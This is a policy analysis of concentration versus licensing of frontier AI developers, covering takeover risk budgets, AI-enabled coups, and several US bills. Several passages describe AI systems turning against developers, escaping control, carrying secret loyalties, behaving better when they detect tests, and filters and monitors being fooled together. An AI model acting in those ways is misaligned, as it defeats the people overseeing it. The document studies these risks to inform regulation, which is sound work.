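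The effect on racing is similarly mixed. A single American project would have no domestic rival, though teams inside it might still compete. It could also pool the country's chips to build a longer lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and politicians who had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it awkward to stop at the crucial moment. Competition also has some good effects, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

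Cutting the number of companies from ten to three has a different effect from cutting it to one. Three companies can race just as hard as ten, as the American developers have shown, but they can watch each other more easily, which helps if they have agreed to slow down.

### A risk budget for three companies

A numerical example from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, illustrates why the number of developers matters. The paper is by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. The group suggests that outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control away from people, and that the government set a monthly maximum.

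As an example, the group supposes that at full speed it takes 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task, and that the chance of a takeover on the way is 75%. Regulation could cut this chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40% chance comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

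If N companies each run a risk r every month for T months, and all these risks are independent, the chance that nothing goes wrong is (1 − r) raised to the power N × T. The total risk is therefore 1 − (1 − r)^(NT). With three companies at 1% a month, it reaches 40% after 17 months, which is close to the 1.5 years in the example. The table shows the total risk over the same 17 months for other numbers of companies.

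| Companies | Monthly risk each may run if the total is 40% | Total risk if each runs 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 82% |

The total in the middle column is 40% in every row, so that column gives no reason to prefer fewer companies. If all three companies merged, the new one would be allowed to take three times the risk. Consolidation makes the world safer only if the regulator leaves the limit at 1%, as in the last column.

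The 1% figure also seems to assume that the dangerous period would last no longer than it would at full speed, although the policy is meant to slow development. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If the companies used that year and took 30 months instead of 18, each of the three could run an average monthly risk of only about 0.6%. The group adds that the early months would probably be less dangerous than the late ones, so the highest permitted monthly risk would be above that average.

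A footnote to the example discusses what counts as a takeover. One test is whether a chief executive can still switch off the company's own data centre, and another is whether the US government can still shut down AI companies. A much later test is whether more than a billion people have died, by which time governments might long since have lost the power to intervene. The group prefers the early tests but admits that they are vague and that people may not agree on them. Assessors who used different tests would give different numbers for the same company.

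Nobody can yet produce such numbers reliably. The group notes that METR's report on the four companies contained no quantitative estimates of risk. An assessor who cannot tell 1% from 3% could not enforce a limit of 0.3%, so a risk budget would be even harder to run with ten companies than with three. The group also points out that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

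The calculation assumes that the risk in each month at each company is independent of the rest. If all three companies instead train their models in the same way, and the method has a hidden flaw that makes any sufficiently capable model turn against its developer, then either all three fail or none does. At 1% a month, the total risk over 17 months would then be 16%, and closing two of the companies would not reduce it. In practice the risks are probably partly shared and partly independent, because frontier developers use similar training methods and hire each other's staff but differ in their security and management. Cutting the number of developers therefore reduces the risk of a break-in or a reckless decision much more than the risk that nobody knows how to align these systems.

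Each company's risk also depends on how many companies there are. A monopolist has less reason to hurry, which might bring its monthly risk below 1%. But with no competitor to take its customers or expose its mistakes, it might also grow careless. A monthly risk of 3% would cancel the whole benefit of having one company instead of three. At 5%, the total risk would be 58%, well above the total for the three original companies. No one has evidence on which of these effects is larger for frontier AI.

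### Control over AI and control over the state

The calculation so far includes only the danger from AI itself, but the main objection to having few developers is about the people in charge of them. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people, whoever controls it will have great influence over the economy and possibly the government.

Forethought gives several reasons why a single project would make this worse. It would combine resources now spread over several companies. Without competitors, it would have little incentive to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the government, because a president has time to deal directly with one project but not with ten. That would make it harder for the government to restrain the project and for the project to refuse government demands.

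The worst outcome is a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would remove an old protection, the need for help from many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. It describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or a chief executive could replace these people with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone could train a secret loyalty into models that the army and civil service later use, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

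Having few developers makes it easier to give AI systems secret loyalties or keep exclusive access to them. If there were only one project, no outside company would have similar technology, and few independent experts could detect a hidden loyalty. The number of suppliers matters less to a government that wants an obedient AI army, though a president would have to win over or coerce each supplier. A coup attempt could also make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI with a lot of power and could hardly ask honest colleagues to check it first.

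Nuclear weapons, the usual comparison for international control, pose less of this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a president could not do much with a nuclear arsenal in a domestic political struggle, whereas superintelligence would be useful for everything. Arrangements that kept nuclear weapons in few hands are therefore weak evidence about whether it is safe to do the same with AI.

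Power can also become concentrated without any plot. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how a laboratory that decides who may use the best models begins to see itself as the governor of the technology. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, has a commercial interest in access to other companies' models. Konwinski does not accuse the laboratories' leaders of bad faith, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system." The objection applies to a few licensed laboratories as well as to a monopoly, since a licence would make a laboratory's position official.

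### One project, a licensed handful or many

The table compares three arrangements. In the last one, developers in many countries publish their research and stay close to the frontier.

| | One project | A licensed handful | Many transparent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the best weights | One well-guarded but prized target | Several targets | Many targets |
| Racing within a country | Little | Strong unless the law limits it | Weaker, since rivals can copy advances |
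| Shutting down an offender | Very costly | Costly | Fairly easy |
| Outsiders able to spot misconduct | Official inspectors | Inspectors and rivals | Inspectors, rivals, academics and the public |
| One group seizing power | Easiest | Harder, unless the few collude | Hardest |

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It could change its mind if, for example, several companies proved impossible to secure, governments failed to regulate racing between them, China didn't speed up in response to an American project, or AI takeover were much more likely than it thinks. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%.

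Forethought has also published the opposite proposal. *An international project to develop AGI* argues that a joint international project would be beneficial mostly because it would have a monopoly on developing AGI, by law or in practice, and would stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. This is a better case for monopoly than one that considers only accidents and theft. But preventing dictatorship is the more difficult of the two, and the monopoly adds to the difficulty.

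People who fear AI takeover can still oppose a single project. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on us, yet he told Rodriguez and Cox that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. In *AI 2040*, his group's scenario for how governments should handle superintelligence, a treaty between the United States and China slows AI research and makes it public. Other companies and countries then catch up, and no small group controls the best systems. People's views on how many developers there should be therefore depend at least as much on whether they think a treaty is achievable as on how dangerous they think AI is.

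Without the treaty, this option is mostly unavailable. For a slowdown in the United States alone, the AI Futures Project recommends that companies publish only their safety research, because publishing everything would give American methods to China with nothing in return. In the near term, the choice is between one project and a few.

The number of developers could also fall without government action, because fewer companies can afford training as it gets more expensive. By Forethought's simple test, there is room for a second developer if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of developing it. If development costs $100 billion and AGI brings in $250 billion, two companies that split the market get $125 billion each and both make money. If it brings in $150 billion, they get $75 billion each and both lose money. A government that wanted several developers might have to help the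 smaller ones. One of Forethought's suggestions is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would limit the lead, but it would also give thieves more places to steal those weights from.

### Would safeguards fix the problem?

Supporters of concentrated development usually accept that it needs safeguards. The four main suggestions are publishing research, dividing control, using outside auditors and limiting what the government may do with the models.

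Publication is the most radical option. Under *AI 2040*'s version, outsiders could see almost everything a company's own researchers see, including code and experiments, but not the weights. Planned Obsolescence explains why an evaluator would want this. Outside scientists would not have to guess in advance which information would matter. Researchers at competing companies, who have the most relevant expertise and a motive to complain, could object to a dangerous practice as it happened. Secret loyalties would be much harder to hide. But the companies would lose very valuable trade secrets, so Planned Obsolescence expects society to rely mostly on auditors.

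A critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan raised the more serious problem that researchers who publish freely may discover an algorithm so efficient that anyone can build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted limits on sharing advanced AI research, like those on military radar and nuclear weapons, and wanted Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo's group replied that limits on sharing would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would keep the agreement stable once both governments knew the secret algorithm, since each could run it without telling the other.

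Neither side can settle this without knowing how much hardware dangerous AI will need. A third participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, publication mainly helps organisations that governments can find, and makes it harder for one of them to dominate. But publication would be a disaster if the remaining 10% contains the algorithm that the critic fears.

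Divided control would let one organisation train the base models while several private companies adapt them and compete to sell them. The organisation would be barred from lobbying and from investing in media companies. Forethought likes the idea but doubts that it would last, because policy would set these limits, and policy is easier to reverse than competition between firms that need customers to survive. The arrangement works while the organisation needs the companies, but once its AI can do their work, the law may be the only reason it still needs them.

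Outside auditors have already had some effect. Five days after METR's November reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own warning threshold, although nobody outside the company knows whether the reports were the reason. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, so readers know that something is missing. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but a legal right of access would make it less dependent on the company's goodwill. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favourable judgements, and would average several assessors' estimates to reduce the influence of any one. Even a perfect audit of whether an AI system might escape control would not show whether its owners are using it to gain power,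 which requires a separate investigation.

The last safeguard is to limit the government. A legislature could ban secret instructions in models used by the police and army, require a court's approval for certain uses, and make officials buy from more than one developer. Such laws would give honest officials grounds to refuse an order. They would be much weaker against a president who controlled both the army's AI and the agency that inspects it.

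The method of regulation also matters. The AI Futures Project notes that a rule limiting the share of compute that companies may use for research applies equally to all of them, and that a bribe to ignore a violation would be comparatively easy to expose. A limit based on estimated risk depends on an assessor's judgement, so a government could use it to hold back a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. The drawback of a compute rule is that it would treat careful and reckless companies alike.

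## Developer licensing: what a licence is and what it would require

Normally a company may build and sell what it likes unless a law forbids it, and a government that wants to stop the company has to prove its case. A licence reverses this. The law forbids an activity in general, and each company has to persuade a regulator to let it go ahead. A full licensing system has six parts:

1. a general prohibition, for example on releasing a frontier model without approval
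2. an application, in which the developer hands over specified evidence
3. a standard for judging the evidence
4. a power to refuse
5. conditions, such as keeping the weights in a guarded data centre
6. a power to withdraw permission if the developer breaks the conditions or the model proves more dangerous than it looked

A regulator that cannot refuse a licence is only keeping a register. If it cannot withdraw a licence, it judges the developer once and has to trust it afterwards. Without a written standard, applicants don't know what is required of them and a court cannot tell whether a refusal was fair. Critics make that last complaint about the Trump administration's informal approvals. Five Democratic senators objected in August to unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic,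 Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, pointed out that the administration's framework was still secret in October.

Several legal tools resemble licences but are weaker, because none of them requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Registration puts a developer on a list, and notification tells the government about an event such as a large training run or an accident. Disclosure laws make developers publish information. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but no official has to approve their models. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state. An audit checks whether a developer has done what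 it promised or what the law requires, and liability makes it pay for harm afterwards.

Congress also has bills of this weaker kind. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators ask companies for figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A regulator could make the same duty a condition of a licence, but the duty alone gives nobody the power to refuse a model.

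Some systems fall in between, allowing the government to object but not requiring its approval. American medicines law uses both this approach and mandatory approval. A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people files an application and may begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops it, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because a company whose application has not been reviewed can go ahead under the first rule but must wait under the second.

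### Company, training run, internal use or release

An early blueprint for licensing AI is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. These problems arise at different times, so a licence that covers only one stage will miss some.

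| The licence covers | The regulator examines | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Management, security, safety staff | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| Each large training run | Plans, security, forecasts of the model's abilities | Abilities that nobody forecast, and improvements made without a large run |
| Internal use | Tests of the finished model, monitoring of agents | Theft during training, and misuse by customers |
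| Release | Tests, and safeguards against misuse | Theft, accidents and AI-run research before release |

Release is the easiest step to license because it is public and has a date. But it is also the last step, so licensing it comes too late to prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Even a licence for internal use might not have prevented that attack, which began during a test, because a regulator that wants test results has to let the company run the tests. To prevent such an accident, the regulator would have to assess the company before testing begins and approve how it isolates its agents.

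There are other reasons to license the company as well as the model. A company may update a model every few weeks, and it can make an old model much more capable by giving it new tools or letting it run for longer. Whether agents can escape or thieves can steal the weights depends mostly on the people and computers around the model. A regulator that licenses five companies also makes far fewer decisions than one that must approve every version of every model.

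Good management does not guarantee a safe model. The regulator also has to decide which companies need a licence, and spending or revenue may be a poor guide. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had three tiers in its July 2026 version, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The lowest tier covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the revenue threshold was $5 billion and the spending threshold $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would therefore have stayed in the lowest tier. It would have had to send the government incident reports and publish a report on any model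 it released, but it would not have needed an annual audit. A release licence would not cover such a laboratory either if it used its models only for research.

Aviation regulators license at several levels instead of choosing one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it.

### How one application might go

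The Texan company plans to train a model on 100,000 chips from February to April, use it internally from July and release it in October. Suppose the law requires a licence at all four steps and uses the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggested: a thorough risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts, precautions that match the risks found, and monitoring after release.

The company applies for its own licence the autumn before. It names the people who can halt a training run, explains how it guards the weights, and shows inspectors the rooms where it isolates agents for testing. In January it applies to train the model. In that application it describes the planned run, uses smaller models to forecast what the new one will be able to do, and says which results would make it stop training. The regulator approves the run on condition that the company tests the model at set points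 during training and reports anything unexpected.

In May and June, company staff and outside evaluators test whether the finished model can hack, help an amateur make a pathogen, copy itself to other computers or sabotage research. They find that it is much better at hacking than the company forecast. The regulator could forbid all internal use, but it would more likely let a named group of engineers use the model from July, without internet access and with a log of everything it does.

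Customers are harder to plan for, because there are millions of them and some are hostile. When the company applies in September to release the model, evaluators get round the model's filters within two days, so the regulator refuses. The company fixes the filters, applies again and releases the model in November, a month late.

If criminals later find another way round the filters, the regulator can suspend customers' access until the company has fixed the problem. The regulator could not do this if the company had published the weights. Withdrawing a licence for an open-weight model would have no useful effect after publication, so the regulator has to make the right decision before the weights are released.

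At every step, the regulator has to decide whether the model is safe enough, with much less evidence than regulators in other industries have.

### The evidence that AI developers cannot yet supply

Engineers check that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how often they would all fail together, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. If an aircraft can fly on any one of three hydraulic systems, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing all three in that hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. This calculation works only if the systems fail independently, so engineers run the pipes through different parts of the aircraft. Nuclear regulators rely on similar calculations to estimate how often a reactor's core might be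 damaged.

An AI model also has layers of protection. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter and uses a second model to watch for misuse, and each layer misses one attack in a hundred. If the three layers fail independently, one attack in a million succeeds. But if the wording that fools one layer fools all three, which is quite likely when the filter and the monitor are themselves language models, one in a hundred succeeds. Regulators have no established method for determining where between those two figures a real system lies.

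The alternative is to test the whole model many times. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, an evaluator therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. Computers can run that many, but making the tests resemble real use is harder, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. Capable models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. A drug cannot do this, which is one reason regulators can trust randomised trials so much.

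Inspectors can much more easily check how well a company protects its weights, whether its records are complete, and whether its model helps amateurs with a laboratory procedure. They can also try to break out of the company's test environment. A licence issued today would therefore mostly certify that a company was careful, much as a bank licence does. That has some value, but the public might easily mistake it for proof that the model was safe.

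A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would have addressed the gap by having the government run a testing programme first, then use the results to recommend standards, certification and licence requirements. This order is sensible if there is time for it.

Until the science improves, the burden of proof could decide most licensing cases in AI, not just the borderline ones as in other industries. If the developer has to prove that a model is safe, the regulator must refuse any model whose tests are inconclusive, and by the standards of aviation it would have to refuse every frontier model. If the government has to prove danger instead, a model with the same inconclusive tests can go on sale.

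### Three bills before Congress

Three bills from late 2026 divide the burden differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

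| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Release | Only with approval | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Allowed unless the government blocks it |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations |
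| Limits on capability growth | None | The regulator may require them | None |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and called for a law requiring every company to accept them. Because the licence applies to release, the Act's central requirement comes too late to address most of the dangers of internal use.

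The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in a model's development. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment, and models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Strictly speaking, the Secretary would have a power to object rather than a power to license, since a model could go ahead if the Secretary did nothing. In practice, the Act could be tougher than the MONITOR Act, because officials would already have tested the model and would have binding standards to apply.

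The draft is also the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, such as compute. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These powers would be broad, and CAISI would first have to settle how to measure a rate of growth. METR's estimates for Anthropic's index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. With a range that wide, a company found to have exceeded a limit would challenge the finding in court.

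The draft's biggest weakness is how long most of it would take to apply. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. In that time, the length of the tasks that AI can finish would grow about 23-fold if it kept doubling every four months, or about sixfold if it doubled every seven months. Even if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have talked of fully automating AI research by then.

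The sponsors have been cautious in other ways. Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the text when they published an outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs described the power to stop models as targeted, for use in cases of serious and immediate danger.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not joined the new one. The July version would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement. Under that text,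 companies would have written their own safety frameworks, subject to federal minimum requirements for the contents, and the largest would have hired an independent verification organisation to assess them. The government would have licensed the verifiers but not the developers.

The "stick" was an emergency order, which worked differently from a licence. Under the July terms, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. If the developer challenged an order, the Secretary had to justify it at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime. At the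 maximum rate, a single violation lasting 90 days would bring a fine of $900 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing from July to September, so the threat of prosecution might matter more to an executive than the fine.

Verifiers under the July bill had to judge whether a developer's precautions ensured that the expected benefits of a model outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion that might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. It would fail at 10%, where the expected loss would be $100 billion. No evaluator can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance in such a case. If the expected benefits were $500 billion, the model would pass even with a 49% chance of catastrophe. Regulators of aircraft and reactors set a maximum risk partly so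 that a product isn't allowed to be more dangerous because it is more profitable.

The bills have become stricter very quickly. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many others, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to meeting these requests. The revised FRONTIER Act would preserve the states' freedom but would not have the government set the safety standards.

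### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, but the company's June 2026 blueprint concentrates on matters other than licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology found in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI had worked out the override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the safety duties would depend. Most of these do not yet exist, and policymakers would have to create them. OpenAI could therefore get the single national rulebook it wants well before the public got a working system of safety checks.

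Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's document. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that policy moves far more slowly than AI. He wanted the government to go beyond President Trump's executive order and make developers test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He took the FAA as his model. Under the proposal, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, companies would publish a safety framework, report on risks at least every six months and tell the responsible agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and the agency could block risky models.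 Congress would override state law only if the federal system was at least as strict.

Many readers of the bill that Anthropic then took to Congress thought it was much weaker. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework.

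In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. A narrow power is defensible, since a government could use a broad one to hold back a company for political reasons, but a regulator would find it difficult to show that a danger is "imminent". A model with a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic next year is very dangerous, but a court might well find that the danger was not imminent.

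A month later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and limit the speed of automated AI research, so that it never became full recursive self-improvement. The government could block risky training, a power that goes well beyond control over release. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable.

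A strength of the wait is that it would slow a company far less at today's pace than in the runaway case that worries Amodei. If a company needs six months to build a model with the help of its previous one, a 90-day wait stretches that to nine months and slows the company by a third. If AI research becomes so automated that building takes one month, the wait stretches that to four months and slows the company by three-quarters. Even if building took no time, a company could produce only about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule's weak point is the phrase "much stronger". A company could release a series of modest improvements internally without triggering the wait, unless the law counted them together.

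Anthropic would do reasonably well under its own proposals. It already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would mainly burden its competitors. A wait that applied to all developers would let Anthropic slow down without falling behind. This does not make the proposals wrong, but it raises the question of whom a licence would protect.

### Regulatory capture and newcomers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Bolt (2026) had accused Congress of the same thing in September, in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*. Capture means that a regulator serves the firms it regulates, often by keeping out their competitors. This could happen in AI without bribery. A licensing agency would probably base its first standards on the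 practices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because nobody else has practices to copy. It would hire from those companies and lose staff to them. Its officials would speak to the same five developers every week and hardly ever to anyone the rules had deterred from starting a company.

Costs could keep newcomers out even if the agency were fair. Suppose an application costs $30 million to prepare. That hardly matters to a company that spends $10 billion on computing in three months, but it adds 10% to the budget of a start-up planning a $300 million training run. Waiting for a decision can cost even more. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over 90 idle days. An established company can use its chips for other work during a review, but a start-up with one project may have nothing else to run on them.

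The usual reply to Sacks's objection is to exempt small companies, as the July FRONTIER Act did with its tiers. This answers much of the objection, because the heaviest duties then fall only on the richest companies. But a small developer that distils a stronger model or finds a better algorithm may reach last year's frontier for a fraction of the price. If last year's frontier models were dangerous enough to need a licence, it is hard to see why a small company's equivalent should not. It would be better to keep the duty and make it easier to meet, for instance by having the government pay for a start-up's tests and give it a decision within a fixed time.

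Critics also accuse the companies of opposite things. Sacks thinks they want strict rules to shut out rivals, while Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft bill was weak because strict rules would hurt its business. A company would like both advantages, with rules that are expensive for newcomers and easy for itself. A bill's terms are therefore better evidence of industry capture than the list of companies that support it. The worrying terms let developers write their own standards, choose their own evaluators or escape stronger state laws. A light disclosure regime could include all three, while the SAFE AI Act draft, which would burden the industry much more, avoids at least the first two.

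A company has more to gain from influencing an agency that can refuse licences than one that can only inspect, because a refusal can destroy a competitor. A licensing agency would therefore attract far more lobbying than a registry. Published standards, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to a court would all help limit companies' influence, as would a rule against officials moving straight to the companies they license.

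### Who would do the testing?

Governments lack people who understand frontier models. METR's specialists spent 28 person-weeks at Anthropic on one question. A licensing office would face many like it, and would compete for the same few experts with companies that can pay them far more.

In aviation, the FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than anyone in government. A flaw in the plane's flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The agency had the power to refuse certification, but it did not understand the software well enough to know that it should.

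Sponsors of the current bills disagree about how to get the expertise. The SAFE AI Act would have the government employ evaluators, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. Organisations like METR already exist and can hire outside civil-service pay scales, so Congress could start the second system sooner. Its drawback is evaluator shopping, where a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator.

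This can happen even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that must accept whichever assessor the agency sends has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe model through. If it can consult five and submit the best report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Anthropic's June framework would create a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the October draft allowed developers to pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rules out outright bribery, but an evaluator who fails a client may still expect to lose the contract next year. The July FRONTIER Act left developers to hire their own verifiers and called for annual reports by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. It would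 be simpler for developers to pay the regulator a fee and for the regulator to choose and pay the evaluator. Drug companies already fund a large part of the FDA's reviews through fees, and they don't choose the reviewers.

### How long would approval take?

Licensing in other industries is slow. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. The operators of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 for a licence to build and run two new reactors and received it in 2012. A frontier model would be obsolete long before either process finished. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow almost sixfold during a ten-month review. Customers would meanwhile turn to foreign developers and open-weight models.

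A regulator would have to decide on an AI licence within weeks, and how it works would affect its speed more than how many staff it has. An official who first sees a model when the application arrives has to start from nothing. Evaluators who have worked inside the company since the training run began will already know its tests, security and incidents, and may need only a few days at the end. This seems to be the best practical argument for the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators. But evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to see things its way, so an agency would have to rotate them.

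Licensing delays can also make people less safe. If a company discovers that its model will help users make a poison, it should be able to fix the fault immediately. A law that treated every change as a new model would leave the dangerous version in service while officials reviewed the fix. The July FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to define which modifications were substantial enough to count. That definition will be hard to write, because a small amount of extra training can either repair a model or remove its safeguards, and the size of the change may not show which it did. One workable rule would let companies add restrictions immediately but require them to apply for approval before removing any.

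## Government permission without a licensing law

No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, but in June and July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both waited for officials to agree before offering their best models to everyone. Critics call this de facto licensing. Whether the term fits depends on what the companies could lawfully have refused to do and what consequences they would have faced for refusing.

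### The executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington foreign-policy think tank CSIS, recounts what followed. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested approving AI models as the FDA approves medicines, and the technology industry objected. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish doubles every four months, it grows 19% in 30 days and 68% in 90, so this was a substantial concession.

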